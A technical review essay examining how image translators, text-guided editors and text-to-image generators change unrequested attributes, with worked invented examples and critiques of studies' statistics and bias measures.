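For faces, Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether translators that turn men into women make causal or spurious changes. Their diagram has three parts:

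- The source photograph determines the person's sex and age labels.
- A hidden confounder also links sex and age, since men in CelebA are more likely to be old.
- The source photograph, sex and age together determine the translated photograph.

Setting the sex to female removes every influence on it and leaves the photographs and ages as they were. ID-GEN therefore gives

P(result under do(female)) = ∫ P(result given female, age, source) · P(age, source),

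where the integral runs over all source photographs and ages. The translator under test supplies the first factor. After generating the results, Rahman and colleagues used a classifier to read CelebA's 40 attributes from each source and its translation. They counted an attribute as added if the translation had it and the source did not.

A small invented example shows what the average does. A thousand source photographs show nobody with earrings:

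| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The translator has inputs for sex and age. When sex is set to female, it adds earrings to 80% of faces when age is set to young and 40% when age is set to old. Young people make up 60% of the sources, so the share of faces that gain earrings is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. If the tester used only the women's photographs, the share would be 72%, because more of the women are young. It would be 56% with only the men's photographs.

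For this diagram, a tester can compute the average by running all thousand photographs through the translator with sex set to female and counting the outputs with earrings. ID-GEN's more elaborate steps matter for harder diagrams, like the one for the digits. For this simpler diagram, the main decision is which photographs to use. Rahman and colleagues' EGSDE examples all start from photographs of men, and if their other source photographs were also of men, their results correspond to the example's 56%, not the formula's 64%.

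The guarantee behind ID-GEN also barely applies here. It requires every combination of source photograph and sex to have some chance of occurring, but a photograph of a man almost never comes with the label female, so the correct translation can't be determined from the data. The guarantee also assumes that each model has learned the right distribution, which is what the test is supposed to find out. The resulting percentages describe how a translator treats a set of photographs rather than estimating an effect of sex on real faces.

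### What EGSDE and StarGAN added

Rahman and colleagues tested two translators. StarGAN is a GAN from 2017 and EGSDE is a diffusion method from 2022. They generated 850 samples.

| Attribute added | EGSDE |
|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 82% |
| Heavy makeup | 69.28% |
| Attractive | 37.61% |
| Young | 24.76% |

StarGAN added each attribute to at most 30% of faces. Rahman and colleagues count lipstick and makeup as causal changes, and "attractive" and "young" as non-causal ones that EGSDE probably picked up from correlations in CelebA. They criticise StarGAN, by contrast, for adding too little makeup. They also ran StarGAN with its age input fixed at young, and 54.68% of the results looked both young and female. They call this consistent, though about 45% of faces did not match at least one of the two inputs.

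Their appendix gives higher EGSDE figures for most attributes, including 87.5% for lipstick, 79.16% for heavy makeup and 29.16% for young. All six percentages there are multiples of 1/24, so they probably come from only 24 pictures. The standard error for "young" would then be about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 850 pictures.

The figure for "young" probably understates how strongly EGSDE changes age, because a face that already looks young can't gain the attribute. If 40% of the source faces looked old, the 24.76% of all faces that gained "young" would be 62% of those that could. The count also leaves out attributes that a translator removes, such as beards or glasses.

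Rahman and colleagues did not run other causal methods on the faces. They argue in the appendix that two existing methods, based on neural causal models and on diffusion, would have to train models for the remaining variables and match the whole joint distribution, even with a pretrained translator. This argument concerns how much training these methods need and leaves open whether they would give a different answer.

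### Two translators trained for different jobs

*EGSDE* (Zhao, Bao and colleagues, 2022) has no input for sex. Its diffusion model learns only from photographs of women. To turn a photograph of a man into one of a woman, it adds noise up to the halfway point of the usual process, then removes the noise as if the picture showed a woman. Two further terms guide each step of the removal. One keeps the blurred overall structure close to the source photograph, and the other pushes the picture away from the source in the features that a classifier uses to tell men from women.

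The classifier can use anything that separates the sexes in CelebA-HQ, including age. If it does, EGSDE will, by design, remove signs of age from a man's face. Zhao and colleagues also measured realism by how closely the results match CelebA-HQ's photographs of women. If most of those women are young, this measure favors translators that make older men look young. The change in age is still a spurious dependence if the tester's standard rules it out, but it follows from the goals the designers set.

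The share of added youth that a tester finds in a single model may also depend on the settings. Zhao and colleagues ran the same pretrained model again with more noise, a stronger push away from the features that separate the sexes, and a weaker pull towards the source's overall structure. The realism score (the Fréchet distance, where lower is better) improved from 41.93 to 30.61, while the average distance from the source photograph rose from 42 to 53.

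StarGAN comes much closer to having a switch. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, gave it a source image x and a list of target labels c for hair colour, sex and age. A tester can change sex and leave the other labels alone. During training, the model also has to translate each result back to the original labels c′, with a penalty of

‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁,

the total pixel difference between the original and the picture that comes back. Choi and colleagues gave this penalty ten times the weight of the term that makes the result match its target labels. It discourages changes that the model can't undo, such as removing the wrinkles that it would need to restore later. This may explain why StarGAN added so few attributes, whatever correlations it learned.

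### The missing same-sex translation

The figures above compare a photograph with a translation in which the sex has been changed, but the translation has also been through the model. Adding noise and removing it again could smooth wrinkles from a face even if the sex stayed the same.

A same-sex translation would separate the effect of changing sex from the effect of translation itself. The tester would leave all the labels unchanged for StarGAN and give EGSDE photographs of women, 1,000 of which are already in Zhao and colleagues' test set. Suppose that 60% of old-looking men came out young, but so did 45% of old-looking women. Only 15 percentage points would then be linked to the change of sex. Rahman and colleagues report no such control, so their 24.76% can't be attributed to sex alone.

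### Who draws the diagram and sorts the attributes?

The tester knows what goes into the translator, so that part of the diagram is reliable, but the link between sex and age is an assumption. In the earrings example, suppose sex influenced age directly and no confounder linked them. Setting sex to female would then change the ages too, and 80% of the faces would have the age input set to young. The share with earrings would be 72% instead of 64%, although the translator and the photographs are the same. Getting this link wrong would affect the result for a translator with an age input, such as StarGAN. EGSDE has no age input, so its count would depend only on the photographs.

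The diagram also doesn't settle which added attributes are legitimate. Rahman and colleagues write that the ground truth is unknown and that they chose the causal attributes using "expert knowledge", citing earlier work on CelebA. Makeup is a debatable choice, since it depends on custom. If they had listed it as non-causal, the percentages would have been the same, but StarGAN's small changes would have counted in its favour.

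### Guidance can strengthen the other inputs

Current diffusion models with attribute inputs add another complication, called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise in a picture both with the attributes c and without them (∅), and the sampler combines the predictions:

ε = (1 − ω) · ε(∅) + ω · ε(c)

At ω = 1, the model simply follows the attributes. A larger ω exaggerates the difference they make, which corresponds roughly to sampling from

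p(x) · p(c given x)^ω.

The thousand invented faces from the opening section show how this can exaggerate a correlation. Suppose a user asks for an old face, and at an early, noisy step the only recognisable feature is whether the face has glasses. With ω = 1, 60% of the faces get glasses, as in the data. With ω = 2, the weights are 0.25 × 0.72² for glasses and 0.75 × 0.16² for no glasses, so the share rises to 87%, and with ω = 3 it reaches 97%. The effect should be weaker once other signs of age are visible, because glasses then add little evidence that the face is old.

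In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on deliberately biased datasets of digits and faces, as well as Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They found that changing only the sampler's settings could strengthen or weaken a trained model's bias, so a tester has to report those settings along with the model. They also warn that a claim that a model amplifies bias needs a baseline from the training data, because a comparison with real-world statistics can't separate bias the model added from bias it copied.

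In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran paired tests on a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ with inputs for smiling, sex and age. They ran the model backwards to find the starting noise behind a photograph, changed one input, and generated the picture again from the same noise. As they increased the guidance weight ω, the requested attribute became clearer, but other attributes changed too. In one example, setting smiling to yes made a person look older and added glasses.

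This happens because ω multiplies the influence of all three inputs, so a request to make a woman smile also strengthens the input that marks her as a woman. Xia and colleagues measured this effect by scoring how well a classifier separates men from women in the results. When they set smiling in an existing method with strong guidance, the score rose by 3.0 points. The increase means that men and women became easier to tell apart, not that women started to look like men. This unrequested change can happen even if smiling and sex were uncorrelated.

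Their remedy gives each group of inputs its own weight:

ε = ε(∅) + Σ ω_m · [ε(c_m) − ε(∅)],

where c_m contains only the attributes in group m. With a high weight on smiling alone, the requested change was slightly stronger than in the other method (13.1 points compared with 12.9), and the score for sex fell by 1.5 points instead of rising. The user must still decide in advance which attributes the request should affect, and the formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy picture.

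Xia and colleagues treated smiling, sex and age as independent, which let them attribute every unrequested change to guidance. But age and sex are correlated in CelebA-HQ. The researchers' scores are all differences from the result at ω = 1, which already includes any link the model had learned, so the comparison removes that link. A tester looking for spurious dependence should therefore measure unrequested changes at ω = 1 first, and then measure how much guidance adds.

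## What else changes when an image editor is told to change hair or glasses?

Text-guided editors take a written instruction and have no separate input for glasses that a tester could switch on or off. The test by Nair and colleagues, which produced about a million images, gives the most detailed account of what else these editors change.

### Four instructions per photograph

Nair and colleagues' list of 169 attributes has several levels. Specific attributes, such as ruby red hair or a stetson, belong to 35 categories, such as red hair or cowboy hat. The categories describe eight features: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, glasses, hat and head position. They left out make-up and facial expressions, which are hard to judge, and changes to the nose or jaw, which would alter the person's identity.

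A language model turned randomly chosen attributes into short instructions, arranged in 35 fixed sequences of four. Ten sequences concern hair, ten concern hats and glasses, five concern pose, and ten mix all three. Each instruction applies to the result of the one before it. The editors started from 549 photographs from CelebA and 517 from CelebSET, a celebrity collection that also has labels for skin tone and age. They ran about 200,000 sequences, or 800,000 edits. The figure of a million images probably also counts the starting photograph in each sequence.

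The six editors were Flux.1-Dev, Flux.1 Kontext-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (better known as Nano Banana), Bagel-Edit, Qwen-Edit and SeedEdit 3.0. SeedEdit edited only the CelebSET photographs, because of its cost. Flux.1-Dev is the only one whose developers optimised it for generating new images rather than editing existing ones.

### The overediting matrix

After every edit, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model that can describe images, labeled the state of the eight features, agreeing with human annotators about 80% of the time. Nair and colleagues call an unrequested change in any of these features an overedit. They count overedits in a 35-by-35 table called the overediting matrix, where each row is the requested category and each column is the category that appeared without a request.

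One of the real sequences starts with a bob cut and then changes the hair colour three times. Suppose an editor applies it to a clean-shaven man with curly black hair, with these invented results:

| Instruction | Unrequested change | Cell that rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a bob cut | Curly hair becomes straight | [bob cut][straight hair] |
| | Black hair becomes brown | [bob cut][brown hair] |
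| Add bright red hair | None | None |
| Change the hair to raven black | Stubble appears | [black hair][stubble] |
| Change the hair to light brown | None | None |

The overediting rate is the number of unrequested changes divided by the number of instructions, here 3/4, or 75 per 100 instructions. One instruction can cause several changes, as the bob cut did, so the rate isn't the percentage of faulty edits. The hair stays straight for the rest of the sequence, but this counts as one change because each picture is compared with the previous one.

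The matrix records changes only in its 35 categories. It has no column for the toothbrush that Qwen-Edit often drew when asked for a toothbrush moustache, and none for age, sex, skin tone or wrinkles. An editor that made a face look twenty years older when adding glasses could therefore have an overediting rate of zero, so these results can't show whether current editors still make the error that Shen and colleagues found in a GAN.

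### Hair edits and accessory edits

The table gives the number of unrequested changes per 100 instructions on the CelebA photographs.

| Editor | Hair | Accessories | Pose | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 15.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| Bagel-Edit | 18.5 | 8.5 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 15.7 |
| Kontext-Pro | 19.5 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 24.9 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
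| Flux-Dev | 66.4 | 68.4 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

Nair and colleagues report an overall average rate of 25, but Flux-Dev raises it substantially. Without Flux-Dev, the average is about 17 on CelebA and 21 on CelebSET. SeedEdit had the lowest rate on CelebSET, at 17.8.

On CelebA, hair instructions caused between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many unrequested changes as accessory instructions in every editor except Flux-Dev. This may be partly because an editor has to redraw the hair to change its style, which can also change its colour and type. Glasses cover a small area and don't change the hair. On CelebSET, however, Nano Banana made more unrequested changes for accessories (21.7) than for hair (17.0).

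Flux-Dev's rates for hair and accessories are nearly equal, which suggests that the request made little difference to how much else changed. Nair and colleagues also used a face-recognition model to compare each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity. Averaged over the four edits, the similarity score fell by 89% for Flux-Dev, from about 0.97 out of 1 to about 0.10, compared with 29% to 33% for the other four editors on CelebA. Flux-Dev had largely replaced the person, and a new face will often have a different beard or hair colour even if the editor has learned no link between either of them and glasses.

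The better editors also did some general damage. For every editor, similarity fell most at the first edit, when a generated image replaced a real photograph. However, a larger drop in similarity can occur with a lower overediting rate. Bagel-Edit lost far more similarity on pose edits (53%) than on hair edits (19%), but made fewer unrequested changes on pose edits. Some of that drop may come from the turned head, and the matrix doesn't cover changes in face shape.

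### Bob cuts and mutton chops

Nair and colleagues call an unrequested change a pattern if it follows at least 15% of the requests for a category. These were the most common:

| Requested | Also appeared | Editors on CelebA | Editors on CelebSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob cut | Straight hair | Bagel-Edit, Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit | Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit |
| Bob cut | Brown hair | Flux-Dev, Qwen-Edit | Flux-Dev, Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit |
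| Mutton chops | Handlebar moustache | Bagel-Edit, Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit | Bagel-Edit, Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit, SeedEdit |
| Mutton chops | Pencil moustache | Kontext-Pro, Qwen-Edit | Not among the most common |
| Straight hair | Brown hair | Bagel-Edit, Qwen-Edit | Not among the most common |
| Curly hair | Brown hair | Not among the most common | Flux-Dev, Qwen-Edit |

They interpret these patterns as spurious correlations. If that's right, an editor asked for a bob also straightens the hair because it has learned to associate bobs with straight hair, and training it on pictures of curly bobs would help. This is plausible, but they didn't examine any editor's training data, and the patterns could have other explanations.

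Some changes may follow from the meaning of the request. A bob is defined mainly by its length, so curly hair can be cut into one, but many people asking for a bob may picture the sleek version. Mutton chops are long side whiskers, and one traditional style joins them with a moustache, so an editor that adds the moustache may be drawing a recognised version of what the user asked for. Other requests make a change unavoidable, since a man can't have both long curls and a buzz cut. Another common result on CelebSET was that some listed feature disappeared when the editor added curly hair. The published table doesn't identify the feature, but if it was a buzz cut or spiked hair, the editor could hardly have kept it.

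The order of the instructions could also explain the brown hair. Ten of the 140 instructions asked for a bob, straight hair or curly hair, and six of those came after an instruction to dye the hair purple, green or blue. If the editor dropped the dye when it restyled the hair, the hair would often return to its natural brown. This would still be an error, but it would mean the editor had failed to preserve an earlier edit, not that it associated bobs with brown hair. The colour list also contains no blond, so the model that classified the pictures may have labelled some blond hair brown.

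Each pattern comes from a small number of instructions. Only two were for a bob. One followed an instruction for pin-straight hair, so if that earlier edit worked, the bob couldn't make the hair any straighter. If both instructions were applied to equal numbers of faces, the other would then have to straighten the hair of at least 30% of its faces for the combined rate to reach 15%. Both instructions for mutton chops were worded "Add sideburn mutton chops" and followed an instruction for purple hair. Hundreds of photographs give a precise rate for that wording, but they don't show whether "side whiskers" would also add a moustache.

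### Subtracting the general damage

A large entry in the matrix can arise because the editor links two attributes or because it changes the second attribute whatever the request. To tell these apart, a tester can subtract the average rate at which the same unrequested change follows other instructions:

excess(r, c) = rate(r, c) − average of rate(r′, c) over the other instructions r′

Here r is the requested category and c is the one that appeared. The average should leave out instructions about the same feature as c, so if c is brown hair, it should leave out every instruction about hair colour.

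Suppose a tester gives two editors the same photographs of people without brown hair and applies each instruction to a fresh copy. The invented figures are the percentages of faces that have brown hair after the edit.

| Instruction | Editor P | Editor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Add a bob cut | 22% | 45% |
| Add round glasses | 3% | 41% |
| Add a goatee | 5% | 44% |
| Look left | 4% | 38% |
| Average of the last three | 4% | 41% |
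| Excess for the bob cut | 18 points | 4 points |

In the raw matrix, editor Q has a larger entry than editor P for bob cuts and brown hair. The subtraction removes almost all of Q's entry, because Q turns hair brown whatever the instruction. Editor P has a specific link between the two, which would have looked minor in the raw comparison.

Subtraction can understate a link in an editor that does a lot of damage, because a face that has already turned brown can't turn brown again. If general damage and the specific link act independently, the tester can divide the excess by the share of faces that the damage did not turn brown. This gives (45 − 41)/(100 − 41), or about 7%, for Q and (22 − 4)/(100 − 4), or about 19%, for P.

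The excess also depends on which edits the bob cut is compared with. Adding glasses or a goatee doesn't require the editor to redraw the hair on the head, but changing the hairstyle does. Suppose editor P also turned hair brown in 20% of requests for spiked hair and 18% of requests for a buzz cut. The bob cut's excess over those two would be only 3 points. Brown hair would then be linked mostly to restyling in general rather than to bobs.

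Nair and colleagues don't report this calculation, but they have released their images, so others could do it. The 35 opening instructions would be the best place to start because they all apply to unedited photographs, so no earlier dye can interfere. Four later instructions ask the editor to keep something as it is, such as "Keep the baseball hat." Changes after these four instructions would give a rough estimate of how much the editor damages a picture by processing it again.

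Even a large excess wouldn't show that a link is spurious. Straight hair would still have an excess if most people understood "bob cut" to mean a straight one. The subtraction removes the effect of general damage, but the remaining excess can come from learned coincidences, the meaning of the request, or both.

### Men, dark-skinned men and older faces

The editors made more unrequested changes to some groups than to others. The table gives the rates for hair instructions on CelebA.

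| Editor | Men | Women | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 18.0 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| Bagel-Edit | 23.5 | 14.4 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| Kontext-Pro | 25.5 | 14.7 | 24.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 30.4 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| Flux-Dev | 85.0 | 51.6 | 78.8 | 62.3 |

On CelebSET, hair edits to dark-skinned men caused 32 to 50 unrequested changes per 100 instructions in the five editors other than Flux-Dev, 1.7 to 2.1 times the rate for the next-highest group. Dark-skinned men had the highest rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of editor and type of edit. The exception was accessory edits by Nano Banana, where the rate was 50.3 for dark-skinned women and 32.9 for dark-skinned men.

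The gap between men and women also appears for instructions that have nothing to do with hair. When told to change only the pose, Kontext-Pro made 21.9 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for men and 12.1 for women. This suggests that the gap is general rather than tied to particular requests.

The list of features could itself produce such a gap, because two of the eight features are beards and moustaches. Suppose an editor has a 5% chance of changing each visible feature of any face. In 100 edits of women's faces, it would make 15 unrequested changes on average to hair colour, type and style. In 100 edits of men with beards and moustaches, it would make 25, because these men have two more features that can change. The ratio is 1.7, the top of the table's range of 1.4 to 1.7, even though the editor treats everyone alike. Counting only changes to the hair on the head would be a fairer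 comparison.

Facial hair is a less obvious explanation for the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. It could still contribute if the dark-skinned men, of whom there were only 16 in 95 photographs, happened to have more of it. The older group on CelebSET is even smaller, with 41 photographs of eight people. Older faces had the higher rate in 21 of 24 comparisons on CelebSET and in all 20 on CelebA, so the direction is fairly consistent. But a significance test that treated hundreds of edited sequences of eight people as independent would overstate the evidence. Sex and age are also correlated in CelebA, and the published comparisons don't separate the two.

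Nair and colleagues also checked whether editors followed 17 instructions for facial hair more successfully on men. They found no clear trend, and Nano Banana did slightly better on women. The matrix doesn't record apparent sex, so it doesn't show whether the women who received beards also started to look like men, as in Bose and colleagues' tests of sex and moustaches.

### Newer editors

Developers have since replaced several of these editors. The Qwen-Edit in the study appears to be the original version, released in August 2025 (Qwen, 2025). Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1 in September 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*). Black Forest Labs promised "precise, pixel-perfect edits" in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (December 3, 2026).

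Tests of slightly earlier versions give reason for caution about such promises. In *PaintBench*, Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked 11 editors, including Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2-dev, to alter pictures of coloured shapes. Each task had exactly one correct answer, so they could count every pixel that changed when it shouldn't have. They divided the number of pixels that changed noticeably by the number that needed to change, so a perfect edit scores 1. The typical ratio was between 1 and 8 for the largest edits, but between 50 and 1,400 for the smallest. At a ratio of 1,400, an edit that should change 500 pixels would change 700,000 of the roughly one million in the picture.

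These shapes have no age or beard, so the results mostly measure general damage. But even general damage may depend on what is common in the training data. Nano Banana 2 exactly reproduced 13.6% of the pixels that should have stayed the same when the colours were standard, and 0.9% when they were unusual. Xu and colleagues suggest that editors have seen far more of the standard colours. If something similar happens with faces, an editor might turn lavender hair brown whatever the instruction. The subtraction would remove that drift, which would come from training but not from a link between brown hair and the requested attribute.

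In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) found both drift and specific links in portraits. They chose 84 photographs, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. They had three newer editors (FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and Step1X-Edit-v1p2) apply 20 instructions to each photograph, such as depicting the person as a senior executive or a wheelchair user. None mentioned race, skin tone or sex. Two models that can interpret images scored the 5,040 results.

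Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the results had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. The lightening occurred across the different kinds of instruction, so it looks like a general drift. Some of it could come from the whole picture becoming brighter, since White people's skin also became lighter, but that wouldn't readily explain the gap between groups. People who rated 500 of the results found the same racial pattern but less lightening overall. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, their ratings averaged about 3.2, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 for the models.

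In a separate experiment, Seo and colleagues asked two of the editors to edit photographs of a man and a woman for each of 50 occupations. The result moved towards the sex stereotypically associated with the job in 84% of cases for FLUX.2-dev and 86% for Qwen. They don't attribute the lighter skin to training data, because establishing that would require experiments that vary the data, the training goals and the way the editor generates images.

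Adding a description of the person's skin tone, hair and facial features to each instruction for FLUX.2-dev reduced the average apparent change in race, rated on a five-point scale, by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people. So at least part of the drift occurs when the instruction doesn't describe the person's appearance. However, with the descriptions added, the editor carried out the requested change less fully, by 0.43 points out of 5.

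Developers can also train an editor to avoid unrequested changes. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1 Kontext-dev, from the same family as Kontext-Pro, in this way. They note that current editors can subtly alter the hair and skin when asked to add glasses. During training, a vision-language model compares several attempts at the same edit with the original image and lists which requested changes are missing and which unrequested ones have appeared. The editor receives a higher reward for shorter lists. Because the lists are open-ended, they could include changes outside the 35 fixed categories, such as an unwanted toothbrush.

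On 600 test images, this training reduced the pixel change outside the intended area by 8.4%. Before the editor receives its reward, a language model removes from the list any change that the instruction "directly implied", so the reward depends on how that model interprets the request. For a bob cut on curly hair, the model would have to classify straight hair as either implied or an error.

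## How does naming one attribute in a prompt shift the others?

An image editor has a photograph to preserve, but a text-to-image generator has only words. To test one, a tester can ask for many pictures of "a musician", then of "a male musician" and "a female musician", and compare the ages, clothes or ethnicities in the three sets. The sets usually show different people, so the tester can't point to a face that aged. The effect is a difference between distributions:

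P(old given "male musician") − P(old given "female musician")

As with attribute inputs, the word does change the pictures, but the change may only reflect how often the attributes occurred together in the training data.

Comparing distributions also takes many images. With 48 images per prompt, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 10 points.

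### Twenty-six occupations, eight axes

In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used a tool called BiasConnect to test whether making a generator's output more varied in one respect makes it less varied in another. They started from neutral prompts for 26 occupations, such as "A photo of a librarian", and added words naming attributes along eight axes.

| Axis | Versions of the prompt |
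|---|---|
| Gender | male, female |
| Age | old, middle-aged, young |
| Ethnicity | white, African American, Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, Hispanic |
| Body type | obese, slim, muscular |
| Environment | working indoors, working outdoors |
| Clothing | in formal attire, in informal attire |
| Emotion | happy, sad, serious, tired |
| Disability | fit, blind, with a hearing aid, on a wheelchair |

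That makes 27 prompts per occupation, including the neutral one. At 48 pictures per prompt, each generator produced 33,696 pictures. Shukla and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, Flux, Playground 2.5 and Kandinsky 2.2. A model that answers questions about images then chose one option per axis for each picture, such as "young", "middle" or "old" for age.

### Intersectional Sensitivity

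Their score, Intersectional Sensitivity, estimates what would happen to axis y if someone balanced the pictures on axis x.

1. Take the pictures from the neutral prompt and measure how far their distribution on y is from a target. The target is normally an equal share for every category.
2. Pool equal numbers of pictures from all the prompts on axis x, such as "male" and "female", and measure the distance again.
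3. Subtract the second distance from the first:

IS(x → y) = distance(neutral) − distance(pooled)

The distance is a scaled Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a completely one-sided set. The score is positive if balancing x brings y closer to the target and negative if it moves y further away.

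With two categories and an equal target, the distance is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of either category. Suppose 30% of the neutral musicians look old, as do 60% of the male ones and 20% of the female ones. The neutral distance is |2(0.3) − 1| = 0.4. The pooled set is 40% old, so its distance is 0.2, and the score for gender's effect on age is +0.2.

### Librarians and athletes

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, clothing had a score of +0.31 for its effect on the emotions of librarians. Informally dressed librarians looked happy and formally dressed ones looked serious, so varying the clothes also varied the emotions. Shukla and colleagues present this as useful for someone who wants varied emotions. For a tester, the same result suggests a spurious dependence, because a user who asks for a librarian in a suit is likely to get a serious-looking one without having asked for that.

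The score for ethnicity's effect on the gender of athletes was −0.40. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to most South Asian athletes being generated as male, but that can't be the whole explanation, because South Asians make up only a sixth of the pooled pictures. If every South Asian athlete were male, and the neutral prompt and the other five ethnicities all gave an even split, the pooled set would be 58% male and the score would be only −0.17. Some of the other ethnicity words must also have changed the share of men.

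Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, found a similar pattern in another generator, SDXL-Turbo, when they added a race to the prompt "tennis player".

| Race named in the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| None | 50.94% |
| White | 56.28% |
| Black | 40.00% |
| East Asian | 35.31% |
| South Asian | 21.88% |

Luo and colleagues describe the South Asian group as severely skewed and the other groups as balanced, although the East Asian figure is also far from even. Pooling the four races equally gives 38% women, which would be an Intersectional Sensitivity of about −0.21. Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contains few South Asian female athletes. They warn that adding races to prompts to diversify the output can worsen its gender balance.

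### Predicting the side effects of a correction

Shukla and colleagues checked their scores against ITI-GEN, an existing method for balancing a generator's output. They used it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to correct bias on each axis separately for all 26 occupations, then measured the effect on the other axes. In 29.4% of cases, correcting one bias made another worse.

That figure counts every negative score, however small. When the neutral share is close to 50%, sampling error from 48 pictures alone gives the score for a two-category axis an error of about 0.14. Even if corrections had no side effects, chance could make up to half of the scores negative. The count is a reason to check for side effects, but a tester would need to repeat the neutral prompt with new noise to learn how many of these cases are real.

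The predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the scores after correction, and 0.91 for musicians. Some correlation is expected because both scores subtract from the same neutral distance. If the neutral, predicted and observed distances varied independently with equal variance, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing the predicted and observed distances directly would avoid this problem. The correlation rose to 0.95 when Shukla and colleagues made the corrections by rewriting prompts. They call this unsurprising because the prediction uses nearly the same prompts.

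In stability tests, removing 8 of the 48 pictures per prompt changed the scores by 10.5%, and removing 32 changed them by 31.3%. Replacing 5% of the answers about the pictures with wrong ones changed the scores by 10%.

InterMit, their correction method, uses the scores to decide which axis to balance next. The user chooses the axes that matter and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. InterMit computes the weighted average distance from the target. If this is above 0.35, it finds the axis whose correction should help most, which is the x with the largest value of

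Σ weight(y) · IS(x → y).

It then replaces the prompt with versions split equally between the values on that axis, generates new pictures, and repeats until the average is low enough. To correct environment for a nurse, for example, it replaces the neutral prompt with equal numbers of prompts that say "working indoors" and "working outdoors".

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33 after 2.38 corrections, compared with 0.52 after 3.15 for ITI-GEN. The two methods differ in both how they choose corrections and how they make them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores contributed. The researchers also used ITI-GEN on more than the three axes it can normally handle.

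InterMit can also benefit from a spurious link between attributes. In one example, balancing ethnicity brought age close enough to its target that InterMit didn't need to correct age. But ages can balance across the full set of images because one ethnic group looks old and another looks young, so the output is more varied overall while each group still matches a stereotype.

### A score of zero with an 80-point gap

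Intersectional Sensitivity compares a pooled set with a neutral set, so it never directly compares "male" with "female". It can therefore miss a strong dependence or indicate one where none exists, as these invented cases show.

| | Neutral: old | Male: old | Female: old | Sensitivity | Male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 80 points |
| Generator B | 80% | 60% | 60% | +0.4 | 0 points |
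| Generator C | 30% | 60% | 20% | +0.2 | 40 points |

In generator A, naming the sex almost determines the age. The age differences between men and women cancel out when the two sets are pooled, so the pool is 50% old, the same as the neutral set. In generator B, naming either sex makes the musicians younger by the same amount, perhaps because any longer prompt does.

The gap in the last column is a better measure of dependence. For an attribute with several categories k, such as emotion, the equivalent is the total variation distance:

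gap = ½ Σ |P(k given word 1) − P(k given word 2)|

The gap between two words is 0 when they give the same distribution and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. Six ethnicity words make 15 pairs, and a tester can report the average gap and the largest. Small samples produce gaps by chance, so the tester can check for this by shuffling the pictures among the prompts, much as CAGE shuffles labels. In Luo and colleagues' data, the gap between White and South Asian tennis players is 34 points.

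The gap doesn't need a target distribution either. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the equal target with the distribution in 48 photographs of computer programmers from Google Images, the score for clothing's effect on itself in Kandinsky changed from +0.88 to −0.79. The generator hadn't changed, but most programmers in the photographs dressed informally, so a balanced mix of clothes now counted as an error.

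*Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, March 2025), an earlier version of the work, included a test that would have detected the dependence in generator A. It tabulated the prompts for one axis as rows and the answers for another axis as columns, then used a chi-square test to check whether the rows differed by more than chance. It dropped any pair of axes with a p-value above 0.0001. For generator A, with 48 pictures per prompt, the chi-square statistic would be about 60, far above the threshold of 15. The threshold is strict enough that, if the average share is 50%, the two prompts have to differ by about 40 percentage points to pass.

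The March version drew an arrow between each pair of axes that passed the test and used Intersectional Sensitivity only to label the arrows. The researchers called the result a pairwise causal graph and acknowledged that it couldn't identify indirect effects. For example, an arrow from clothing to emotion could mean that formal clothes lead to older faces, and older faces to serious expressions. The later paper uses the scores without the test. In his thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), Shukla covers the tests separately under the name BiasGraph.

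### Does the changed word alter only one attribute?

A prompt can change attributes other than the one it is meant to set. "Working indoors" mentions work as well as a place, so it may also change what the person is doing. In the disability prompts, "fit" is supposed to mean having none of the listed disabilities, but a generator may draw someone athletic. If body type then changes, the link comes from the meaning of the word, not from a coincidence in the training data. A tester can check for this by repeating the experiment with different wordings.

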